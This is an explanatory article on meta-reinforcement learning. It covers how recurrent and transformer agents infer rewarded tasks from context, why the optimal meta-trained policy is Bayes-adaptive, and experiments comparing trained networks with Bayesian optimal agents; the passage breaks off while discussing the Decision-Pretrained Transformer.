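# Meta-trained agents that infer their reward, and what goal they have

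## Learning to learn across many tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an artificial agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Ordinary reinforcement learning typically produces an agent with one skill, such as driving on a particular race track, whereas a meta-RL agent enters an unfamiliar task, works out from experience what earns reward there, and then does it. Researchers took up the method mainly because it makes adaptation fast. It is also an unusual case for the study of what goals machines acquire in training, because what such an agent pursues changes with the task.

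### Policy, reward and return

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment answers with a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities for the possible actions. In most current systems a neural network computes the policy, and the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine which rule it computes. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

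G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate these terms with a racing game. The observation includes the track and the car's speed, the actions are steering and braking, and the reward is one at the finish and zero everywhere else. Without a discount, a slow finish would have the same return as a fast one. With γ at 0.99, the return is about 0.37 for a finish after 100 steps and about 0.13 after 200, so faster finishes have higher returns even though the reward doesn't depend on speed.

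During training, the agent makes some attempts, and the training algorithm computes their returns and shifts the weights slightly to make the actions that led to high returns more probable. This repeats many times. The algorithm needs the reward to compute these updates, but the policy does not need it as an input. For example, a network can learn to drive when its only input is the picture of the track.

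### From one task to a task distribution

An agent that trains in a single maze will learn the way through that maze and little else. If the maze keeps changing, a memorized route is useless, so training favors a general way of exploring mazes (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*). The collection of mazes, together with the probability of each, is the task distribution, and θ can stand for whatever distinguishes one task from another. According to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), the tasks in practice usually share their possible states and actions but differ in what they reward, how the world responds to actions, or where the agent starts. The survey's running example is a robot chef that trains in many kitchens so that it can quickly learn its way around a customer's kitchen.

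The agent does not observe θ, though the designers generally know it because they built the tasks. *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) describes meta-RL as a problem with many tasks in which the identity of the current task is hidden from the agent. The agent needs memory to identify the task, because a policy that responds only to the present observation cannot use what happened earlier.

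*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) presented nearly the same solution in November 2016. Both used a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of internal activations, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Training begins by drawing a task at random. The network starts with a blank hidden state, and at every step it receives the current observation, its own last action and the reward that action brought. In *RL²*, another input marks the end of an attempt. When an attempt ends, the environment returns to a starting position but the hidden state carries over. After a fixed number of attempts, the task ends, the hidden state goes back to blank, and a new task begins.

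Duan and colleagues call the whole stretch with one task a trial, and each attempt within it an episode. (Wang and colleagues say "episode" for the whole stretch, which can confuse a reader of both papers.) The training algorithm raises the average return of whole trials:

J = Σ p(θ) · E[G | θ]

Here the sum runs over the tasks, p(θ) is the probability of a task, and G is the return summed over all the episodes of a trial. Summing over the whole trial changes which behavior gives the highest return. In one experiment by Duan and colleagues, the agent looks for a target in a random maze, gaining 1 on reaching it and losing 0.04 with every step. The maze stays the same for the whole trial, so the best plan is to explore efficiently in the first episode and walk straight to the target afterwards. If G counted only the current episode, remembering the layout for later episodes would not increase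 it.

Two processes here can be called learning. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights slowly over many tasks. The inner loop is the agent's adaptation within a trial, which changes only its hidden state. Beck and colleagues also describe methods whose inner loop adjusts the weights, but a recurrent network doesn't need this. A commenter in the forum discussion *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* objects to calling the inner loop "learning", since in other cases people call conditioning on observations "adaptation". The label matters little, because the agent's behavior measurably improves with experience while its weights stay fixed.

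### A row of slot machines

*What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) gives the simplest demonstration. An agent has ten pulls per trial on two slot machines. One machine always pays 1 and the other never pays, and the paying machine is chosen at random for each trial. The trained network picks a machine at random for its first pull, then uses the paying one for the other nine. Its average total is 9.5, the highest possible expected score, because the first pull earns 0.5 on average and the other nine earn 1 each.

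Duan and colleagues made the problem harder. They gave each machine its own probability of paying out, between 0 and 1, which stayed fixed during a trial and was redrawn for the next. One pull is no longer enough to identify the best machine, so the agent has to divide its pulls between trying machines out and playing the one that looks best. With ten machines and 100 pulls, random play earned 49.9 on average. An approximate form of the Gittins index, a classic method for this type of problem, earned 82.8, and the trained network earned 83.5 without anyone having programmed a strategy into it. On the largest version, with 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, less than the 463.7 for the Gittins index.

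To show that the network could adapt without changing its weights, Wang and colleagues trained it on 20,000 two-machine trials of 100 pulls each, then froze the weights and ran 300 new trials. The network still came to favor the better machine. It lost less to bad pulls than two standard hand-designed algorithms did, but more than the Gittins index. The published curves average the five best of 100 training configurations, so they show results that this kind of training can reach but may not reach every time.

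The network learns behavior suited to the tasks it trained on. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues linked the two machines, so that a high payout rate on one meant a low rate on the other. Networks trained on linked machines did very well on them and worse on unlinked ones, where a bad result from one machine gives no information about the other. The best policy for a task distribution is a Bayesian one, which weighs the possible tasks by their probability given the evidence.

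Researchers now train language models in the same way. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, up to three episodes at each task. After a failed episode, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and both the record of the episode and the reflection stay in its input for the next one. This text carries information between episodes, as the hidden state does in a recurrent network. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of sampled attempts, this training raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, also keep past attempts and reflections in the model's input, and train the agent to maximize the reward of the final episode, so it can use the earlier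 ones to explore.

An agent's context is everything it has seen so far in a trial, whether stored in a hidden state or in a page of text. This is why the inner loop has a newer name, in-context reinforcement learning. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, note that the early recurrent agents did well mostly on tasks similar to their training tasks. One hypothesis is that such a network identifies the most similar training task and acts as if it were doing that task.

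### Credited reward and displayed reward

In the 2016 experiments, the training algorithm used the reward to update the network's weights, and the network received the same number as an input. Credited reward is the reward that the training algorithm uses, and displayed reward is any reward signal that the agent can observe.

Wang and colleagues separated reward's role as an input from its role as a training signal by removing it from the network's inputs and changing nothing else. The training algorithm still credited good pulls, but performance fell to chance on all the slot-machine tasks. This happened because the training signal can only push the weights towards a policy that does well on average across tasks. When each machine is equally likely to be the good one, a network that does not receive its payouts as input cannot do better than guessing.

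Within a trial, the displayed reward works as evidence about θ. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network gets five pulls on eleven machines. Nine machines pay 1, one pays 5, and the eleventh pays a small amount between 0.1 and 1 that encodes which machine pays 5. A payout of 0.2, for example, means machine two. Trying the other machines one by one until the good one turns up would earn 11 on average. The trained network pulls the eleventh machine first and then the good one four times, which earns about 20.5. If the eleventh machine pays 0.2, the network uses that number to pick machine two, even though 0.2 is less than any other machine pays.

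Putting rewards in a model's context does not by itself make the model learn from them. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) took ordinary language models, gave them no further training, and showed them their earlier attempts at a task with a score beside each. Seeing the attempts helped the models, but the scores hardly mattered. In tests with Qwen-3.5-9B, improvement was almost the same when the experimenters inverted the scores, replaced them with random ones or left them out. In a stricter comparison, with six models and a fixed set of stored attempts, only 14 of 360 pairings of a model with a programming problem showed a gain that depended on the scores being true. The results differ from those with the slot machines partly because the network of Wang and colleagues had learned over thousands of trials that its payouts were useful. The tasks also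 differ, since a programming problem already states what the program must do, so a score adds little, whereas payouts are the only guide to choosing between unmarked slot machines.

### Finding out what earns reward

An agent can learn what a task rewards by seeing the reward, or its designers can tell it the task. Beck and colleagues call the second approach multi-task reinforcement learning and regard it as an easier version of meta-RL, because the agent doesn't need to explore to identify the task. Alver and Precup used this approach to test what their network was remembering. They trained a second agent, wiping its memory after every pull and telling it from the second pull onwards which machine paid out. It behaved just like the agent with a memory, which suggests that the memory had been storing the identity of the task.

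The remaining way is to read indirect cues. Suppose the makers of the robot chef fit their laboratory kitchens with sensors that detect scratched counters and water damage, and compute the reward from these. The customers' kitchens have no such sensors. The training algorithm can still use the laboratory readings, so there is credited reward, but there is no displayed reward, and the robot has to rely on whatever it can observe that correlates with the readings. Beck and colleagues say that an inner loop without reward may still learn to maximize reward "by maximizing its correlates".

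When an agent gets its goal through language, the distinction between being told the goal and inferring it from cues is less clear. In *What is inner alignment?*, alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a language model that learns to play new board games from their written rules. The rules state how to win, but the model has to extract the goal from the text, and if the wording is unfamiliar, it may plan very well for the wrong goal.

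Whichever way the information comes, the agent's behavior follows it. Wang and colleagues adapted a classic experiment of 1949 in which Harry Harlow had monkeys choose between two objects, one of which hid food. In their version two pictures appear on a screen, and for the length of a trial choosing one of them brings a reward of 1 and choosing the other a penalty of 1. The first choice is a guess. From the second choice onwards the successful networks always picked the rewarded picture, wherever it appeared on the screen, and they did so with pictures that had never come up in training. (With the best settings, 43 percent of the training runs got this far.)

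Such a network may seek out a picture in one trial and avoid the same picture in the next, with no change in its weights. A neutral name for it is a reward-inferring agent, because its behavior depends on what the context suggests is rewarded. Within a single trial, it is natural to say that the agent's goal is a particular picture or machine, but no one picture or machine is its goal in every trial. What goal, if any, does it have across all of them?

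## Why the best meta-trained policy is a Bayesian one

The outer loop pushes the weights towards the policy with the highest expected return over the task distribution. In each context, that policy acts as if it had worked out the probability of every task it might be facing, and it chooses actions for the information they bring as well as for their immediate reward.

For example, an agent might have two slot machines. The safe machine pays 0.55 on every pull. The unknown machine pays 1 on every pull in half of all trials and 0 on every pull in the other half, and the agent isn't told which kind of trial it is in. The hidden variable θ is therefore either "good" or "bad", each with probability 0.5. Whether the agent should try the unknown machine depends on how many pulls it has left.

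### From expected return to a posterior

Let τ stand for a trajectory, the full record of one trial, and let π stand for the policy. With the expectation written out, the training objective J becomes

J(π) = Σ p(θ) Σ P(τ | θ, π) G(τ)

The second sum runs over trajectories, and P(τ | θ, π) is the probability that the policy produces the trajectory τ in task θ.

Now take a single context c partway through a trial. The agent may arrive at the same context in several different tasks, and since it cannot see θ, it has to respond in the same way in all of them. Let Q(θ, c, a) be the return the agent can expect from that point on if the task is θ and it takes action a. The contribution of that action to J is

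Σ p(θ) P(c | θ, π) Q(θ, c, a)

where P(c | θ, π) is the probability of arriving at c in task θ. By the definition of conditional probability, p(θ) P(c | θ, π) equals P(c | π) p(θ | c), so the same contribution can be written as

P(c | π) · Σ p(θ | c) Q(θ, c, a)

The factor in front is the probability of reaching c across all tasks, and it doesn't depend on the action the agent takes there. If it is above zero, the best action is the one that maximizes the sum, which is the average of the action's values across tasks, weighted by the posterior p(θ | c). The posterior appears even though the objective doesn't include Bayes' rule. This is because the agent has to choose one response for a group of tasks that look alike, and tasks that lead to c more often count for more.

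The posterior itself comes from comparing how well each task predicts what the agent has seen:

p(θ | c) ∝ p(θ) × Π P(outcome | θ, earlier context, action)

The product runs over the steps so far, and an outcome is the observation and reward that followed an action. The ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. In the example, a payout of 1 from the unknown machine has probability 1 if the machine is good and 0 if it is bad, so a single pull is enough to tell which it is.

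### The state and the belief together

The value Q depends on what the agent will do later, when it has seen more and its posterior has changed. Finding the best action now therefore requires working out how each action would change the posterior.

In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) solved this problem in principle long before meta-RL existed. They considered a controller acting on a system whose random disturbances follow fixed but unknown probabilities. They expanded the state to include both the physical condition of the system and an "information pattern", which records what the controller has learned. In one of their examples, a random push of 0 or 1 hits the system at every step, and the controller tries to hold the system near zero without knowing how likely a push of 1 is. It needs only the current position and the numbers of ones and zeros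 so far, not the whole sequence of pushes.

This construction is now called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a term used in the title of Duff's 2002 dissertation, *Optimal learning: Computational procedures for Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. When θ is hidden, the agent's observations lack this property, because a payout from ten pulls ago still helps to predict the next one. Humplik and colleagues prove that adding the posterior, also called the belief b, to the state restores the property. If two contexts lead to the same state and belief, the same action is best in both.

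The best achievable return then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

V(s, b) = max { r̄(s, b, a) + γ Σ P(s′, r | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) }

The maximum is over actions, and r̄ is the action's expected reward, averaged over tasks weighted by the belief. The sum is over next states s′ and rewards r, and b′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on that outcome. When trials have a fixed length, s includes the number of steps left. The policy that picks the maximizing action in every state and belief is the Bayes-adaptive policy, which many papers call Bayes-optimal.

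Reward has two roles in this equation. Credited reward is averaged in r̄ and added up in V, while displayed reward matters only through b′, as evidence about the task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, in its 2024 version of the equation, assumes that the agent already knows the reward function and is uncertain only about how the world responds to its actions, so rewards carry no information. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives the form that meta-RL needs, where the belief also covers the reward function. If the agent cannot observe its reward, the equation still holds, with the belief update using only what the agent does observe.

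### Solving the two-machine example

With one pull left, information has no further use. The safe machine pays 0.55 and the unknown one pays 0.50 on average, so the safe machine is better.

Suppose the agent has two pulls left and tries the unknown machine first. That pull earns 0.50 on average and reveals whether the machine is good or bad, which are equally likely. If it is good, the agent pulls it again and earns 1, and if it is bad, the agent goes back to the safe machine and earns 0.55. The second pull is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775, for a total of 1.275. Starting with the safe machine earns 0.55 and reveals nothing about the unknown one, so the second pull is again worth 0.55, for a total of 1.10. The unknown machine is now the better first choice, although its expected payout is still 0.50.

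The table compares the expected total of this policy with those of three others. The first is given θ from the start. The second, called certainty equivalence, acts as if its current averages were certain. The third, called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling, draws one value of θ at random from the posterior before each pull and acts as if that value were true.

| Policy | 1 pull | 2 pulls | 100 pulls |
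|---|---|---|---|
| Knows θ | 0.775 | 1.55 | 77.5 |
| Bayes-adaptive | 0.55 | 1.275 | 77.2 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.525 | 1.175 | 77.0 |
| Certainty equivalence | 0.55 | 1.10 | 55.0 |

Certainty equivalence does badly because the agent estimates the uncertain machine's value at 0.50, which is less than the safe machine's 0.55. It pulls the safe machine, learns nothing, and so makes the same choice for the rest of the trial. Duff and Barto discuss this failure in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*. They note that a policy that looks poor at first may be very good, but an agent that acts only on its current estimates may never collect the evidence that would show this.

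Posterior sampling does explore, but it ignores how much the information is worth, so it tries the unknown machine half the time even on the last pull. This loses little reward here, but the loss can be much larger, as Zintgraf and colleagues show with a grid in which the agent has to find a hidden goal. The Bayes-adaptive policy searches the possible cells in an efficient order. Posterior sampling picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route there, and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already searched. From the second 15-step attempt on, the Bayes-adaptive policy performs as well as a policy that knows where the goal is, while posterior sampling needs six attempts to reach that level.

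The Bayes-adaptive policy tries the unknown machine only because doing so has a higher expected return. Some reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, but the calculation above includes no such bonus. As Zintgraf and colleagues point out, a Bayes-adaptive policy gathers information only when doing so raises its expected return within its horizon, the period over which rewards count toward the return.

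How much exploration is worthwhile depends on that horizon. If b is now the probability that the unknown machine is good and N is the number of pulls left, trying it is worthwhile whenever

b > 0.55 / (0.45N + 0.55)

With one pull left, b has to exceed 0.55. The threshold falls to about 0.38 with two pulls and 0.11 with ten. With a hundred, an agent should try a machine that has little more than a 1 percent chance of being good. Discounting reduces the value of exploring. In the two-pull trial, a discount factor below about 0.22 makes the second pull count for so little that the safe machine is again the better first choice. The same network with the same inputs would thus learn to explore or not depending on how its designers define the return.

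### How training gets there without computing a posterior

Solving the Bellman equation directly is possible only for small problems. Duff and Barto describe a decision-maker who has twenty flips to divide between two biased coins and wants as many heads as possible. Each flip has four possible results (two coins, two faces), so there are about a trillion possible records of twenty flips. Keeping only the counts of heads and tails for each coin reduces these to 1,771 combinations, but few problems compress so well. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) write in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* that the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the horizon even for a simple finite problem. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) treats meta-RL as exactly a Bayes-adaptive control problem and adds that tracking the exact posterior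 is generally intractable in complex settings.

Meta-training avoids the calculation by sampling. Suppose the unknown machine pays 1 on 80 percent of pulls in good trials and 20 percent in bad ones, and 0 otherwise. Of 1,000 training trials, about 500 are good and 500 bad. If the agent starts with the unknown machine in all of them, the first pull pays out in about 400 of the good trials and 100 of the bad ones. The network has the same context in these 500 trials, so its weights have to produce a single response for all of them. Four fifths of these trials are good, which matches the posterior probability of "good" after one payout, 0.8. The network is trained on trials in this proportion without being given the probability as a label.

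Among the 500 trials in which the first pull paid out, a second pull on the same machine pays out in about 340, or 68 percent, which is better than the safe option's 0.55. Among the 500 in which the first pull failed, a second pull pays out in only 32 percent, which is worse. If there is one pull left, updates that raise the average return will therefore make the network stay after a payout and switch after a failure, as an agent computing posteriors would.

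Ortega and colleagues made the argument in general form in 2019. When training draws a task at random and then generates experience from it, they wrote, the samples are "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule". An agent that has already seen a context c receives its next observation with probability

P(x | c) = Σ p(θ | c) P(x | θ, c)

although the program that runs the training only ever drew one θ and simulated it.

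The argument begins with a network that only predicts. It outputs a probability for each possible next observation, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observation that occurred. The predictor with the lowest expected loss matches P(x | c), the probability of the next observation x given the earlier observations c, so a network that minimizes this loss makes Bayesian predictions. For example, if a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the ideal probability of heads after h heads in t tosses is (h + 1)/(t + 2). After two heads and a tail, that is 3/5.

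Learning to act requires an additional step, because the best policy isn't available to generate the training data. The template of Ortega and colleagues therefore alternates between two processes. In the first, the network learns to estimate the future return of each action. The training algorithm compares the estimate for the action taken with the sum of the reward that followed and the estimate for the next action, then reduces the squared difference. The estimate that minimizes squared error is the average over trials that share a context, which is the posterior-weighted average. In the second process, the policy shifts gradually from choosing at random to choosing the action with the highest estimate. Ortega and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, would also work.

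After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent updates only its memory. To act well, it has to keep a sufficient statistic of the context in memory, a summary that loses nothing relevant to later decisions. For the coin, the counts of heads and tails are sufficient, so heads-then-tails can lead to the same memory state as tails-then-heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network of 20 memory cells on coin sequences of length ten and plotted its internal states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice much like the one the counts would form.

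The result concerns what the network does, and it constrains the internals only loosely. Ortega and colleagues point out that nothing in the objective forces the memory to be as compact as possible, so a network may use different internal states for contexts that call for the same response, and two training runs may arrive at different arrangements. A network may also track less than the full posterior. Humplik and colleagues observe that many tasks don't require the whole belief for optimal action. With one pull left in the two-machine example, it is enough to know whether b is above 0.55. A Bayes-adaptive policy therefore need not contain anything that an observer could read off as a list of tasks with probabilities. (How closely real networks match the Bayesian optimum, in behavior and inside, is a matter for experiment.)

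### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

The context contains the agent's own past actions and their results, but the agent must treat only the results as evidence when it applies Bayes' rule. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone who watches the expert open box 1 can conclude that the prize is in box 1, because the choice reveals what the expert knows.

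Now suppose a model that has learned to predict the expert must choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it infers that the prize is certainly in box 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have inferred the same about box 2. The paper calls this a self-delusion. Until the model opens the box, it should still put the chance that the prize is inside at one half.

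The two ways of updating differ by a single factor:

treating the action as evidence: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

treating the action as the agent's own: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) P(o | θ, a)

Here o is the outcome, and do(a) denotes an intervention, an action set from outside rather than chosen depending on θ. P(a | θ) describes how the choice of action depends on the hidden variable θ. The expert's choice depends on θ, but the choice of an agent that cannot see θ does not, so for that agent the factor is the same for every task and cancels. In the paper's words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

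A simulation in the same paper shows how much harm the extra factor can do. Of five slot machines, the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. In one run, a model that imitated this expert and counted its own choices as evidence pulled machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, even though machine 1 was the best and the pulls paid out only five times. Each time the model chose machine 3, the choice multiplied the odds on machine 3 against machine 1 by 0.6/0.1, or six. A failed pull alone would have cut those odds to a third, but the choice and the failure together doubled them, so the model became more confident in machine 3 with every failure. When the experimenters treated the actions as interventions, the model tried the machines more widely and then settled on the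 best one. In each of the three runs printed in the paper, it chose machine 1 for at least eight of the last ten pulls.

Meta-RL avoids the error by default because the actions during training come from the agent's own policy, which never has access to θ. Among trials that share a context, the agent's next action is therefore independent of the task, so the network has no correlation to learn. Humplik and colleagues show this algebraically by deriving that the policy's action probabilities cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. Imitating recorded human behavior doesn't prevent the error, because the people knew things that the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* extends the warning to language models that learn from human text and then continue from their own output. The error fades when observations clearly reveal the task.

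### What the result assumes

The derivation shows which policy is best. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reports that, according to earlier theory, agents that fully optimize the objective are Bayes-optimal "by construction". Saying that an agent "fully optimizes" the objective involves several assumptions.

The network must be able to represent the Bayes-adaptive policy, and its memory must be large enough to hold the sufficient statistic. In the worst case, where no two contexts can share a memory state, the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with the length of the trial. Mikulik and colleagues add that no one yet has a precise measure of how much a network can effectively represent, so this condition is hard to check in advance.

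Training must also find the best policy, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The assumption is harder to satisfy in reinforcement learning than in prediction, because the policy determines which data the training algorithm receives. If an agent in the two-machine example settles on the safe machine early in training, it stops generating the trials that would show the value of trying the other one. The template described above therefore starts with random actions and reduces the randomness slowly.

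The prior is the training distribution, whether or not it matches anyone's beliefs. Suppose the designers make the unknown machine good in only one trial in five. With two pulls, trying it first now has an expected total of 0.84, compared with 1.10 for the safe machine, so the best policy never tries the unknown one. In a trial where the unknown machine is good, this agent earns 1.10 when it could have earned 2, but its policy is still optimal for the training distribution. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) states that a Bayes-optimal policy is the best one given that the task came from the prior, but may not be the best one for the actual task. *VariBASed* (2026) distinguishes the program that generates training tasks from the prior that describes the agent's real uncertainty. If the two differ, meta-training will fit the policy to the program.

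The objective is also an average, so it ignores risk. In a two-pull trial, trying the unknown machine first yields a total of either 2 or 0.55, while pulling the safe machine twice yields a certain 1.10. A cautious person might take the 1.10, but the Bayes-adaptive policy takes the gamble because only the expected total counts. Ortega and colleagues suggest that designers who want caution could change how they sample tasks in training, for instance by more often sampling tasks on which the policy does badly.

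Even if all these conditions hold, the result doesn't determine what the agent does in every context. An action's contribution to J in context c is multiplied by P(c | π), the probability of reaching c. Where that probability is zero, J is the same whatever the agent does. In the original version of the example, no training task has an unknown machine that pays 1 on the first pull and 0 on the second. If the agent saw these payouts, both values of θ would give them probability zero, so Bayes' rule would yield zero divided by zero and there would be no posterior to act on. One network might return to the safe machine and another might keep pulling the unknown one, and both could be optimal under the training objective.

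Such contexts can arise without any change in the tasks. In the two-pull trial, the best policy never starts with the safe machine, so J does not depend on what it would do after starting there. J also depends very little on what a policy does in extremely rare contexts. A loss of 1 in a context that comes up once in a million trials lowers the expected return by a millionth, so training has very little to correct.

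A network's behavior in contexts it didn't train on depends on how it generalizes from those it did. Ortega and colleagues note this for unseen combinations of input and memory and for sequences longer than those in training. Two networks can therefore be equally Bayes-optimal on the task distribution and behave differently outside it, which limits what we can conclude about the agent's goal from the theorem alone.

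## How closely trained networks match the Bayesian optimum

The Bayes-adaptive policy is the best one for a task distribution, but a trained network may fall short of it. To measure the gap, researchers need tasks simple enough that they can calculate the optimum. Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2020 on fourteen small tasks. Their networks behaved almost optimally, but the networks' internal states matched those of a Bayesian agent less closely.

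### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Ten of the tasks involve only prediction. The network sees 20 random outcomes in a row and gives probabilities for each one before seeing it. Three tasks use a coin of unknown bias, three use a variable with three possible values, and four use continuous quantities.

The other four tasks are slot-machine problems with two machines, 20 pulls and a discount factor of 0.95. To find the best pull, Mikulik and colleagues used the Gittins index. The index gives each machine a number that depends only on that machine's own record, and the best player always pulls the machine with the highest number. The number is the guaranteed payout per pull at which a player would do equally well by taking the guarantee forever or by trying the machine first. For example, the unknown machine from the earlier two-machine problem has an index of about 0.95, although its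 average payout is 0.50, because a bad machine costs the player only one pull and a good one keeps paying. (The index is exactly optimal only when play has no fixed end, so for 20 pulls it is a close approximation.)

The networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with a memory of 64 numbers for the prediction tasks and 512 for the slot machines. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task, starting from different random weights. Training lasted ten million steps for the prediction tasks and a hundred million for the slot machines.

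### Behavior during and after training

For prediction, the measure of behavior was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal probabilities and the network's, summed over the 20 steps. This is the network's average extra loss from not predicting optimally. If the optimal probability of heads is 0.60 and the network gives 0.58, the divergence for that step is less than 0.001.

Mikulik and colleagues used a different measure for the slot machines, because several policies can be equally good. They compared the network's total reward over 500 trials with the Gittins player's. This measure is more lenient, since a network is not penalized for choosing differently from the optimal player when the choice does not affect reward.

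By both measures, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agents. They also handled 30-step trials, although they had trained only on 20-step ones.

Copies of the networks saved during training show that the ten runs behaved differently from one another at first, then approached the optimum along similar paths. The networks learned to handle some steps of a trial before others. Mikulik and colleagues concluded that the Bayes-optimal policy is a fixed point of training, meaning that further training leaves it unchanged. None of the runs they describe got stuck in a poor policy, such as always playing a safe machine, though a task with two machines and 20 pulls gives little opportunity for this.

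The result depends on memory. Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with networks that saw only a window of recent steps. Performance dropped sharply when the window was short. Extending the window to the length of the trial restored almost all of the lost performance on some tasks, including the three-valued ones, but on others performance leveled off below the LSTM's.

### When one machine simulates another

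Two agents can behave alike but work differently inside. To compare their internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues treated each agent as a state machine, a system in which the current state and the next input determine the output and the next state. The state of a network with fixed weights is its memory, and the state of a Bayesian coin predictor is the count of heads and tails.

Machine M simulates machine N if there is a translation φ from N's states to M's states that meets two conditions:

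- when both machines start in corresponding states and receive the same inputs, M is always in the state that φ assigns to N's current state;
- in corresponding states, both machines give the same output for the same input.

If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Suppose one coin predictor stores the whole sequence of flips and another stores only the counts of heads and tails. The counting predictor simulates the sequence predictor, because every sequence translates into a pair of counts. The sequence predictor does not simulate the counting predictor, because heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both lead to the counting predictor's state "two heads, one tail", which would have to translate into two different states of the sequence predictor.

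Real networks have continuous states, so Mikulik and colleagues tested for approximate simulation. They reduced the network's memory to its main directions of variation, keeping one direction for each number in the Bayesian agent's state (two to four). They then trained a small separate network to act as φ and measured two errors on 500 new trials. State dissimilarity is the error in translating the states, and output dissimilarity is how much the output changes when the translated state replaces the original.

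The Bayesian agent simulated the trained networks well, with low errors of both kinds. The output error was not negligible when the networks simulated the Bayesian agent. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need, such as the order of the coin tosses. Some of the error may also come from the method. To place a Bayesian state in a network, they set a few directions of its memory and filled in the rest with average values, which could produce a memory state that never occurs in normal use.

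The successful direction is weaker evidence than it may seem, because near-optimal behavior in the prediction tasks almost guarantees that the Bayesian agent can simulate the network. If two sequences of tosses leave a network in the same state, it will make the same later predictions after both. A network that predicts optimally can therefore reach the same state only after sequences with the same counts, so its states can be translated into counts.

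State dissimilarity alone is also a poor measure of what training achieved. It was often no lower in trained networks than in untrained ones, especially on the slot machines. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect": a large random network tends to send every history to its own point in memory, so the information is there before any learning. The reduction to a few directions has the same problem. After training, those directions captured between 88 and 97 percent of the variation in memory, but in ten of the fourteen tasks they had captured even more before training. Training did clearly change the output, so the case for a shared structure depends on both errors being low together.

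*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) later applied the same simulation test to two-machine problems, comparing an ordinary recurrent agent with one that had additional modules for prediction. The agent with these modules had lower errors in both directions. So rewarding good actions is enough for near-optimal behavior on small tasks, but a memory that closely resembles a Bayesian belief seems to also require a training signal for prediction.

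### What the memory carries, and where it fails

Alver and Precup studied this question in 2021 by controlling what the agent could remember. They proposed that the memory acts as a belief about which task the agent is in. Besides their slot-machine test, they used a corridor with a goal worth 10 at either the left or the right end. The agent started between the two ends, searched for the goal in the first of two episodes, and walked straight to it in the second. An agent that lost its memory between episodes, but learned after the first episode which task it was in, behaved the same way.

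Neither test shows that the memory tracks degrees of probability, because in both environments the agent is certain of the task after one episode. The evidence for graded beliefs comes from tasks such as the coin tosses, where the right answer shifts a little with every toss.

Alver and Precup also used the idea to explain failures that other researchers had reported. Recurrent agents do poorly when rewards are rare, because a step without reward gives them little evidence about the task. In one earlier experiment, an agent that had learned to walk a simulated ant robot forwards could not walk it backwards. The training distribution did not include walking backwards, so no belief the agent had learned to form would have led to it. On Alchemy, a complex benchmark for meta-RL, a similar agent did about as well as random play unless it received the task's identity in training. Alver and Precup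 did not test these explanations, but the failures show that a network can be far from the optimum on harder tasks. *METTA* (2026) lists exploration with sparse or delayed information about the task among the major challenges for meta-RL.

### Good returns without Bayesian updating

Since 2023 much of the research has moved to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Researchers often train these networks by imitation. One such method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, trains the network to predict the best machine in a task from a record of pulls and payouts. In theory, given unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful network, it learns the posterior probability that each machine is best. A network that picks machines with these probabilities is doing posterior sampling.

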